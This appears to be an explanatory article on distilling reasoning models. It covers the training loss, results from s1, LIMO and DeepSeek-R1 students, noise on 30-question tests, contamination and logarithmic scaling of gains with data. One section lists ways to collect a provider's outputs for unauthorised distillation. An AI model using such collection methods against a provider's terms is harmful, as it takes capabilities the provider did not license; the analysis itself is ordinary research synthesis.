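# Training on a reasoning model's outputs: how much data a rival needs to improve its own model

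## How does training one model on another's reasoning work?

A language model writes text one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before answering, which helps most on mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps. Other developers can collect what a reasoning model writes and train their own models on it, which is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the one trained on them is the student. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes distillation as a dominant low-cost route to specialised skills. Companies that sell access to expensive models worry about how cheap it is. How much a rival could gain depends on how many outputs it can collect and how much of the working they contain.

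### What a reasoning model returns

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer guide for the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first writes a reasoning trace, which is its full working, including false starts. The customer may then receive a reasoning summary, a shortened account of the trace. Here the summary is three lines of division with remainders (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21) and the result, 21. The final answer comes last and also explains the method, so the customer can see worked steps even without receiving the trace. On hard problems the trace can be much longer than the rest of the output. OpenAI puts the hidden reasoning at a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

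In 2026, customers of the big American services do not see the trace. Anthropic does not return it under any setting. A separate model summarizes it, and current Claude models return the summary only if the customer asks. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies summaries only on request. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini customers receive a summary too, but pay for every token of the full trace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to its *Thinking Mode*, returns the chain of thought itself (another name for the trace) beside the answer. Anyone can also read the traces of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for others to run. OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass the raw trace along. OpenAI's hosted models do not offer this feature.

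### From questions to a trained student

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that follows the usual steps. The developer first chooses questions, in this case 30,000 from DeepMath-103K, a public collection of mathematics problems. The developer then needs a reasoning model's responses to them. DeepMath-103K already included three traces per question from DeepSeek-R1, 90,000 in total. Next, the developer filters the responses. Luo and colleagues discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens and built training sets of 30,000 examples from the rest. A developer who knows the right answers can also discard responses that got them wrong. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model, the student, to predict the remaining responses token by token. Finally, the developer tests the student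 on questions it has not trained on.

Each training example is a single piece of text. *Compress-Distill* (2026) puts the question in the user's message and the trace in the reply, between a pair of markers and followed by the final answer. An answer-only version leaves out the trace and its markers. The student reads the question but trains only on predicting the reply.

"Predicting" has an exact meaning here. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) gives the standard loss, the number that fine-tuning tries to make small:

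$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{|r_i|}\log P_S\left(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i,\, r_i^{(<t)}\right)$$

Here $q_i$ is the $i$-th question, $r_i$ is the teacher's response to it, $r_i^{(t)}$ is the $t$-th token of that response, and $P_S$ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens.

Suppose the whole response is "GCD = 21" and each of its three parts is one token. Before training, the student gives "GCD" a probability of 0.5, "=" 0.8 and "21" 0.25, each given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39 = 2.30, and most of it comes from the number because the student gave it the lowest probability. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower the loss. If the three probabilities rise to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the loss falls to 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.69 = 1.02, and the student's chance of writing the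 whole response rises from 10% to 36%. The loss doesn't depend on whether 21 is correct, so the student learns the teacher's mistakes just as well, which is why the responses are filtered.

### What text leaves out

Distillation originally used much more than the teacher's text. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match the teacher's whole probability distribution. Their example is an image classifier looking at a BMW. The classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and such ratios carry information about how the teacher generalises. A plain label ("BMW") carries none of it. To make the small probabilities count in training, the three researchers softened the distribution with a temperature $T$:

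$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the network's raw score, or logit, for class $i$. A higher $T$ flattens the distribution. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it also had to match the large one's softened probabilities. In another run Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one output setting, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, having learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

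A language model produces a distribution of this kind at every token, over its entire vocabulary. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, worked with models that share a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. At each position their basic loss is

$$\sum_{v} p(v)\left(\log p(v) - \log q(v)\right)$$

where $p$ is the teacher's distribution, $q$ the student's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If $p$ puts all its weight on one token, this shrinks to $-\log q$ of that token, which is the fine-tuning loss again. So text from the teacher is the same lesson with everything removed but the token it happened to pick. The loss of information may be smaller than the vocabulary suggests, though. When Ghita and Desai kept only the 15 or so most probable tokens at each position, the student did no worse on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Fifteen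 weighted alternatives are still more than one.

A rival can seldom get even those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose their logits, and in 2025 Microsoft listed token probabilities among the features that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its cloud service. If the service hides the reasoning trace, the rival also lacks the text that the probabilities would apply to. Matching distributions also assumes that teacher and student share a vocabulary, as Luo and colleagues point out, and models from different companies often do not. Researchers call training on text alone black-box distillation, and training that uses the probabilities white-box distillation. From here on, "distillation" means the black-box kind unless stated otherwise.

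### Why a trace teaches more than a bare answer

Suppose the training example for the divisor problem contains only the question and "21". The correct procedure yields 21, but so does the wrong rule of multiplying together the distinct primes that divide both numbers, here 3 and 7. (For 8 and 12, that rule gives 2, and the right answer is 4.) A student that has learned the wrong rule gets no correction from this example. Training on the trace corrects it from the first line, because the wrong rule would never produce 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147. The trace also splits one long step into several short ones, and each of their tokens adds a term to the loss.

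*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares training on final answers to reading an expert's polished proofs, and training on reasoning traces to watching the expert find them. *CoT Information* (2025) quantifies the difference. If a rule the student might learn gives wrong answers on 1% of questions, a bare answer exposes it about once in a hundred examples. A trace exposes it whenever any step looks wrong, even if the final answer matches. The more often that happens, the fewer examples the student needs. Simulations with simple artificial rules closely matched the theory, but real language models are very different from those rules, so I would rely on the theory for the direction of the effect and not for its size.

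*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, and testing it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before this training, the model scored 0.76%. Training on questions and answers alone raised its score to 3.43%, while training on reasoning from three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. A starting score below 1% is suspiciously low, and part of the jump may come from the model learning to format its answers as the test requires. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the gap was much narrower, with scores of 11% after training on answers only and 12% to 16% after training on reasoning.

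### Reinforcement learning and pass@k

According to Luo and colleagues, recent reasoning models, the kind used as teachers, gained most of their skill through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than imitation. The model generates its own attempts at a problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The training text is on-policy, meaning the learner generated it. This method needs no teacher, but some attempts must succeed, because a model that always fails has nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore often distil first and apply reinforcement learning afterwards.

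Because a model's attempts vary, its test score depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, and pass@k is the chance of solving it in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half has a pass@1 of 50%, and so does a model that solves every problem half the time. With ten attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50%, while the second scores 99.9%. A rise in pass@1 alone therefore doesn't show whether a student model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve or has begun to solve new ones.

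### Who may distil whom

Companies commonly use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own flagship models, and researchers routinely fine-tune open models on the traces of stronger ones. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, presents it as a cost-effective way to move skills between models. The dispute is over permission, and the training runs can be identical with or without it. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence. It reserves "adversarial" for collection that often relies on covert or indirect access and often breaks the provider's terms. "Unauthorised distillation" is a more neutral phrase for any distillation that breaks the provider's terms or access rules, whatever the motive.

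The brief describes several ways of collecting data. The simplest is to send a model many chosen questions and keep the responses. Collectors may also ask for the reasoning behind the answers, have the model criticise and improve reasoning that they supply, or have it grade other models' work and explain the grades. Another method is to train the student until a second program can no longer tell its responses from the teacher's. The usual targets are mathematical and scientific reasoning, programming with tools, the interpretation of images, and general problem-solving. The Forum concedes that all these requests also have innocent uses, which makes detection hard. It says the student's eventual ability depends on the number of outputs collected and the computing power available, but gives no figure for either.

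### Counting outputs and measuring gains

The available figures use four units that are easy to confuse. A question is a problem put to the teacher. An exchange is one request to a model and its response. A training example is a question and response that survive filtering and enter the student's training set. Tokens measure the amount of text. One experiment by Luo and colleagues had 30,000 questions, 90,000 traces and 30,000 training examples. Exchanges can also outnumber questions when the model uses tools. In DeepSeek's sample code, one question about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou takes three requests, because the model must look up the date and then the forecast before replying. A long programming task might take hundreds of requests and still yield one training example. Reported campaigns by rival developers run to millions of exchanges, and nobody can convert that number into training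 examples without knowing what the exchanges contained.

Examples also differ in length. Ghita and Desai's main training set had 536,258 examples and 905.7 million tokens for the student to predict, or about 1,700 per example. Based on the lengths OpenAI gives for its own models, a thousand full traces could hold from a few hundred thousand to tens of millions of tokens.

"Improve" can also mean several things. The weakest claim is that the student scores higher on one benchmark, as the small Llama model did on GSM8K. The student may still get worse at other things, and Luo and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on traces for one task can erode a model's general abilities. A stronger claim is that the student has gained a new skill, meaning that it solves kinds of problem it could not solve before, even with many attempts, and preferably some that do not resemble its training questions. The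 strongest claim is that the student matches its teacher, which nobody can establish without testing the teacher as well. The small digit network of Hinton and colleagues came close to this on one narrow task, removing 72 of the 79 errors that separated it from its teacher. The Llama student that rose from 1% to between 12% and 16% on MATH also improved, but it remained far behind the commercial models whose reasoning it had trained on.

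## Can about a thousand reasoning traces improve a model?

About a thousand reasoning traces can improve a model that is already strong. In early 2025, three research teams fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from reasoning models. Qwen is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 32 billion parameters, and it normally writes short solutions. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 examples, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 800, and *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used 17,000. All three reported large gains on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. But scores on only 30 problems are noisy, and other models have gained much less from the same data.

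### A thousand traces out of 59,000

Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly competition mathematics with some science, law and logic. They sent every question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking and saved the trace and the final answer. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, which left 51,581, and then removed every question that the student or a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they chose 1,000 questions across about 50 fields, favouring questions with long traces. The final set holds about 4.7 million tokens, and fine-tuning on it took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

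The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%. Its score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

The experiment's best-known result, 56.7% on AIME 2024, includes a second technique called budget forcing. When the student is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", so the student continues. This needs no extra training data. Of the 30-point rise, training on traces accounted for 23.3 points (seven problems) and budget forcing for 6.7 (two problems). The two effects overlap somewhat, because training also makes the student reason for longer. When Li and colleagues trained the same student on about 4,600 long traces, its average output on an AIME problem grew from 825 tokens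 to 15,902.

A week after releasing the first model, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1 for the same 1,000 questions. The new version, s1.1, reached 56.7% without budget forcing, and adding budget forcing did not raise the score. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats s1.1 as the main reference model of the family.

### How much the selection mattered

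Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the student on other selections from the same pool, and compared the results with thinking capped at about 30,000 tokens. After training on the chosen 1,000 traces, the student scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, 93.0% on MATH500 and 57.6% on GPQA. With a random 1,000, it scored 36.7%, 90.6% and 52.0%. With a set spread evenly over the fields, regardless of difficulty, it scored 26.7% on AIME, the same as before training, though it improved to 91.2% on MATH500 and 54.6% on GPQA. The 1,000 longest traces gave a better result than the chosen set on GPQA, at 59.6%, and a worse one on MATH500, at 90.4%. On AIME, the 95% interval for the difference between those two sets ran from 37 points worse for the longest traces to no difference. Training on the whole pool gave 53.3%, 92.8% and 58.1%, and used 394 chip-hours instead of 7.

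The team trained on only 1,000 examples, but it needed Gemini's responses to all 59,029 questions before it could choose them, because the selection favoured long traces. A developer who stopped after 1,000 requests would probably get a result closer to that of training on the random set, which gained 10 points on AIME instead of 23. But the developer can recover part of the advantage without the teacher by finding the questions its own model fails before sending any of them.

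### Eight hundred examples against a hundred thousand

Ye and colleagues filtered even more strictly. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed any that a small mathematics model solved within four attempts. A stronger reasoning model then made 32 attempts at each remaining problem, and the team kept the 2,125 that it solved only one to three times. Three open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, wrote several solutions to each. The team scored the solutions by length and by the frequency of words such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore", and kept the 800 with the highest scores.

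Training on these 800 examples raised the student's score from 16.5% to 63.3% on AIME 2024 and from 79.4% to 95.6% on MATH500. Its average over ten tests, including Chinese examinations and GPQA, rose from 49.9% to 78.1%. Ye and colleagues also trained the same student separately on two much larger public datasets. It scored 50.2% on AIME after training on OpenThoughts, which has 114,000 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. After training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems with solutions, it scored 6.5%, below its original 16.5%.

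The NuminaMath result is weak evidence about quantity, because its solutions are short worked answers and not reasoning traces. Li and colleagues found that even about 4,600 short NuminaMath solutions cut the student's MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, while the same number of long traces raised it to 89.2%. OpenThoughts is a fairer comparison, but it also covers science, programming and puzzles, and most of the ten tests are mathematics. So 800 hard mathematics problems with long traces can beat a large general set at mathematics. These comparisons don't show whether more traces of the same kind would help, though Ye and colleagues' own 2,000-example version reached 69.6%.

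### What a 30-question test can show

If a model has a true success rate $p$ and the test has $n$ questions, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $n = 30$, the standard error is 0.091, or about 9 points. A model whose true accuracy is 50% will score between about 32% and 68% on 95% of such tests. A gain is the difference between two noisy scores, so its standard error is larger. It equals the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. For the AIME 2024 results, this gives the following, in percentage points.

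| Training data | Before | After | Gain | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, chosen 1,000 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 23.3 | 12.2 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, random 1,000 | 26.7 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Ye and colleagues, 800 | 16.5 | 63.3 | 46.8 | 11.1 |
| Li and colleagues, 17,000 | 16.7 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 11.3 |

The last two gains are 4.2 and 3.5 times their standard errors, far too large to be due to chance. The gain from the chosen 1,000 is 1.9 times its standard error, just below the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. The gain from the random 1,000 could easily be due to chance.

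This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because each student was tested on the same 30 problems before and after training. The better comparison is between the number of problems it newly solved and the number it no longer solved. If the *s1* student gained seven problems and lost none, the chance of a result that lopsided from luck alone is about one in 64. If it gained nine and lost two, the chance is about one in 15. The 8.6-point gain on MATH500, a larger test, has a standard error of only 2 points, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

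The smaller differences are well within the noise. These are the two extra problems solved with budget forcing and the one-problem gap between the students trained on the chosen 1,000 traces and on the full 59,000. Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that the full pool offers no substantial gain, but their 95% interval runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. On MATH500 the interval is narrow, about 2.5 points either way, but both students scored about 93%, so there was little room for a difference.

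Besides sampling error, scores vary with how each team runs the test. Before any training, the same student model scored 26.7% in one team's tests and 16.5% and 16.7% in the others'. Muennighoff and colleagues had the model always pick its most probable next token, while Ye and colleagues averaged four attempts generated with some randomness. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) raised one 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 80% by changing only such settings. Gains measured within one experiment are still informative, but *s1* and *LIMO* can't be meaningfully ranked by their final scores.

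### Drawn out or newly taught?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that a thousand examples are enough because the student was exposed to vast amounts of reasoning in pretraining, its initial training on trillions of tokens of text. On this view, fine-tuning only activates an ability the student already has, which researchers call elicitation. Ye and colleagues hypothesize that elicitation requires a student that already has the relevant knowledge and examples that show it how to use long chains of reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the *s1* result. The rival explanation is that the traces teach mathematics or methods that the student lacked.

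If the elicitation explanation is right, a few traces can improve a developer's model a lot, but the developer's own pretraining limits how good the model can get. Mistakes in the traces should also do little damage, and the trained model should mostly solve problems that it could sometimes solve before training.

The evidence supports the first prediction fairly well. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the *s1* traces correct, but the student still improved. Li and colleagues tested this directly by altering 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another open-weight reasoning model, and training a fresh copy of the student on each altered version. They also trained a copy on an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers. The scores are averages over AIME 2024, MATH500 and two other mathematics tests.

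| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 44.5 |
| All reasoning deleted, worked solution kept | 49.5 |

Two of the four tests have only 30 and 40 questions, so the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 4 points. The 3.2-point drop from wrong answers is within that error. Shuffling the steps caused a larger drop of 10.2 points, which removed the whole benefit even though every step was still there.

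The table rules out the possibility that the student was learning facts from the traces. A student can't learn arithmetic from examples in which half the digits are random, so it must have known the arithmetic already. Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and content doesn't, which goes a little too far. A trace with a wrong final answer can still consist mostly of sound steps, and the student could no longer do mathematics at all when every digit was scrambled.

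To test the second prediction, Li and colleagues measured the untrained student's pass@k, the share of problems it solved at least once in k attempts, on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench. The untrained student needed about 2 to 16 attempts to match the trained student's score with one, and its score was still rising at 128 attempts. Training made the student more reliable at problems it could already solve in some attempts, but this experiment gives no evidence that training let it solve problems it couldn't solve before.

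That is still a real improvement for anyone who doesn't already know the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues had the untrained student attempt each problem up to 64 times and took its most common answer, but it still scored lower than the trained student. The right answers were among its attempts, but the student couldn't identify them.

Training on the traces does seem to make a model more likely to check its work. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary models recover from a wrong approach in fewer than 1% of their attempts at mathematics problems. When the researchers interrupted failed attempts by two untrained models and inserted a doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?", about 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, even though the inserted words didn't identify the mistake.

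They also showed that a small training set can remove the habit. They asked five models to solve problems without expressing doubt, kept 800 correct solutions from each, and trained each model on its own solutions. All five got worse on AIME 2024, although neither the mathematics nor the author of the traces had changed. The strongest model fell from 80% to 43%, but that drop may be exaggerated, since 80% was its score under the most favourable settings and it scored 50% under the least favourable.

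Li and colleagues also removed the sentences containing words like "wait" and "but" from the traces, and the student's average fell only to 63.0%. The changes of direction probably survived in the rest of the trace, so the student could learn to backtrack without the words that usually signal it. That would reconcile this result with the previous one, which it seems to contradict.

The traces, then, elicit mathematics the student already knew and teach it a way of working that it rarely used before. The quality of the traces may still matter. Trained on the same 1,000 questions, the same student scored 50.0% on AIME 2025 with R1's traces and 26.7% with Gemini's. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried traces from Claude 3.7, which worked less well than R1's.

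### Students that gained little

If the mathematical knowledge comes from the student model, a student that knows less mathematics should gain less from the traces. Ye and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on their 800 examples. It has the same architecture and size as the newer student, but its pretraining data was weaker, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 9.2% on AIME 2024 and about 65% on MATH500, while the newer student scored 63.3% and 95.6%. Size also mattered. Trained on the same 800 examples, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on AIME and a 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%.

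Outside the Qwen family, the results are mixed. Li and colleagues trained eight students on their 17,000 traces, and seven improved noticeably on several tests. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained very little on OlympiadBench. Before training, it had solved fewer than 10% of those problems even with eight attempts at each, so it had little existing ability for the training to bring out.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues retrained a range of models on the 800 *LIMO* examples and found that the gains did not generalise to all of them. Qwen2.5-7B and two Qwen3 base models improved, by as much as 2.6 times on AIME 2024. Other models of similar size, with similar scores beforehand, got substantially worse, so a model's test score before training is a poor guide to whether a thousand traces will help it. They attribute the difference to how closely the teacher's style matched what each student was already likely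 to write. "Wait", for example, appears 77 times in the average *LIMO* response. The students that improved already gave such words a reasonable probability, while those that got worse gave them a very low one.

### Had the students already seen the tests?

If the test questions were in Qwen's pretraining data, some of its success after training on the traces may have come from memory. *s1* and *LIMO* both screened their training examples for overlap with the tests, but that screening didn't cover Qwen's pretraining data.

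*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested whether models had memorized test questions by showing them the beginning of each question and asking for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is related to the student model in these experiments, completed 54.6% of the MATH500 questions word for word when given the first 60% of each question, and 39.2% when given the first 40%. It completed six of the 30 AIME 2024 questions from the first 60%. The Qwen3 models behaved similarly.

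Contamination isn't limited to Qwen. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) computed contamination scores on MATH for small models from several families. Falcon3-3B-Instruct had the highest score, 70.8%, compared with 51.2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 45.9% for Qwen3-4B, 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B and about 15% for Pythia-1.4B, the comparison model. Since the Llama model scored higher than the Qwen model, familiarity with the test can't be the whole reason that Qwen students gain more.

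Memorised answers should also raise the score before training, which makes the gain smaller. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) uses this argument to defend its own method, which solved 72 MATH500 problems that the underlying model had failed to solve alone. The argument is good but not conclusive, because a model may have partly memorised a solution that it can retrieve only when it works at length, which is what the traces teach it to do.

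The AIME 2025 problems are a better check because they appeared in February 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, so the student can't have memorised them. The original version of *LIMO*, trained on 817 examples, scored 44.6%, according to the project's code page (GAIR-NLP, *LIMO*, 2025). The student trained on 1,000 R1 traces scored 50.0%, about the same as DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which scored 49.6% after training on 800,000 examples. The student trained on Gemini traces scored 26.7%, down from 50.0% on the 2024 problems.

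Muennighoff and colleagues list no 2025 score for the untrained student. If it would score no higher on the 2025 problems, which it had never seen, than the 17% to 27% it scored on the 2024 ones, then training on the R1 traces raised its 2025 score by at least 23 points, and training on the Gemini traces may not have raised it at all.

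## How do the gains grow as the number of traces rises?

On AIME 2025, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on 1,000 traces did about as well as one trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples. Smaller students need far more data and keep improving for longer. One 7-billion-parameter student scored 54% on AIME 2024 after 100,000 examples and 69% after 1.2 million. Scores tend to rise by a similar number of points each time the data grows tenfold, but that number depends on the student, the test and the quality of the data.

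### DeepSeek's 800,000 examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six open-weight models on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 are reasoning examples, for which an intermediate version of R1 wrote several responses to each question and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, so the model produced more responses than the dataset contains. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and came largely from the pipeline for DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that doesn't write long traces.

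The set has 395,285 examples in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, about 20,500 in science and logic, and 177,812 in a general category. The general examples make up 22% of the set but only 6% of its tokens because they are short.

The student models were trained on the data for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems. The models' scores are below, in percent.

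| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

Trained on the same data, the smallest student scored 44 points lower on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter one. Above 14 billion parameters, AIME scores barely differ, perhaps because those students are within about 10 points of their teacher.

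The most surprising result is that Llama 8B reached 50% on AIME with 800,000 examples. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, a model of the same family and size gained very little on olympiad problems from 17,000 traces, apparently because it had little ability for the traces to draw out. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) found that 100,000 examples raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from about 5% to 37% on AIME. The comparison with Li and colleagues' result is loose because the tests differ, but it suggests that a large dataset can give a weak student some of the ability it lacks.

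DeepSeek published results for only one dataset size, so its students give a single point on the curve and not its shape.

### More questions, or more responses to each?

A developer can enlarge a dataset by sending the teacher new questions or by collecting more responses to the questions it already has. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting point of DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter student. They built seven datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the responses. The first four had one response per question, so they grew only by adding questions. The fifth added both questions and responses. The seventh had about the same questions as the sixth but nearly twice as many responses, with an average of almost six for each of its 383,000 questions.

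Both methods worked. Between the third and fourth datasets, 16,000 more mathematics examples raised the score by 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points on AIME 2025. The extra responses in the seventh dataset raised the AIME 2025 score from 41.3% to 49.3%. To separate the two effects, Liu and colleagues fitted this equation to the seven results:

$$z = a\log_2 x + b\log_2 y + c$$

Here $z$ is the average score on the two AIME tests and two editions of LiveCodeBench, $x$ is the number of questions, and $y$ is the average number of responses to each. The fit gave $a = 4.8$ and $b = 2.6$, and the equation accounted for 98.9% of the variation in scores. This is limited evidence for the equation, because one with three adjustable numbers will usually fit seven points closely.

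The researchers rescaled both base-2 logarithms to have a standard deviation of 1, so $a$ is the gain from raising the logarithm of the number of questions by one standard deviation, not the gain from doubling the questions. Across the data, questions increased by 3.4 doublings and responses by 2.5. For those ranges, the coefficients imply rough lower bounds of 2.6 points per doubling of questions and 1.9 per doubling of responses.

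New questions therefore seem to be the better use of a request, but good ones eventually run out, and Liu and colleagues recommend collecting more responses to each question as the practical alternative. The advantage of new questions may also be small. Guha and colleagues held the total at 31,600 examples and found that collecting 16 responses per question did about as well as collecting one.

### The logarithmic rule

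Plots of these results usually put the number of examples on a logarithmic scale, where the scores fall near a straight line:

$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10} N$$

$N$ is the number of training examples, and $b$ is the number of points gained each time $N$ grows tenfold. Doubling $N$ gains about $0.3b$ points. Under this rule, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 adds as many points as going from 100,000 to a million, although the second step takes 100 times as many new examples.

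Guha and colleagues published scores for models trained on three sizes of one dataset. The table is based on the assumption that the 12,000-example run used the same student as the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The last two columns give the gain per tenfold increase in examples between neighbouring sizes.

| Test | Untrained | 12,000 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Gain per tenfold, 12,000 to 100,000 | Gain per tenfold, 100,000 to 1.2 million |
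|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.0 | 34.0 | 54.3 | 69.0 | 22.0 | 13.6 |
| MATH500 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.6 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.7 | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 40.7 | 43.7 | 64.5 | 3.3 | 19.3 |

The least-squares line for AIME 2024 is

$$\text{score} \approx -35.4 + 17.4\log_{10} N$$

It gives 35.5%, 51.5% and 70.3% at the three sizes, which are off from the measured scores by 1 to 3 points. Adding 1,000 examples would raise the score by about 5 points for a set of 1,000, but by less than a hundredth of a point for a set of a million.

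Three data points are too few to establish a law. The middle score lies above the line and the outer two lie below it, as they would if the curve were flattening. The flattening is clear on MATH500, where the score rose by only one point between 100,000 and 1.2 million examples. Guha and colleagues also report that dataset size had no effect on scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

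On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, almost three-quarters of the gain came after the first 100,000 examples. About a fifth of the full dataset is programming, so if the 100,000-example set had the same mixture, it contained only about 21,000 programming examples. A developer who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that more data hardly helps with code.

### Where the rule breaks

The line can't be right for very small or very large numbers of examples. It falls to the untrained student's score of 15% at about 800 examples, and below that it would mean that training makes the student worse. It reaches 100% at about 61 million examples and keeps rising. Scores must stay between 0% and 100%, so the straight part can only be the middle of an S-shaped curve.

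The line was also fitted to only one dataset, and students trained on two others scored 12 or 13 points below it. For 804,745 examples it predicts 67% on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5%. For 2.2 million examples it predicts 75%, but the student of Liu and colleagues scored 62.0%. From the first student to the second, scores rise by about 15 points per tenfold increase in examples, close to the fitted 17.4, even though different teams made the datasets. Better data therefore seems to raise the whole line without changing its slope much.

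On this line, a 12-point gain takes about five times as much data. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on an older OpenThoughts dataset of 114,000 examples did worse still, scoring 29.3%, about 23 points below the line. Closing that gap would take roughly 20 times as much data.

A larger student scores higher with few examples and gains less from additional data. The 800 *LIMO* examples took a 32-billion-parameter student to 63.3%, a score that the line for the 7-billion-parameter student reaches only at about 480,000 examples. For the larger student, going from 1,000 R1 traces to DeepSeek's 800,000 examples raised the score from 56.7% to 72.6%, or 5.5 points per tenfold increase. That figure is rough, because these students came from different teams and slightly different starting models, and a 30-question test is noisy, but it is less than a third of the slope for the smaller student.

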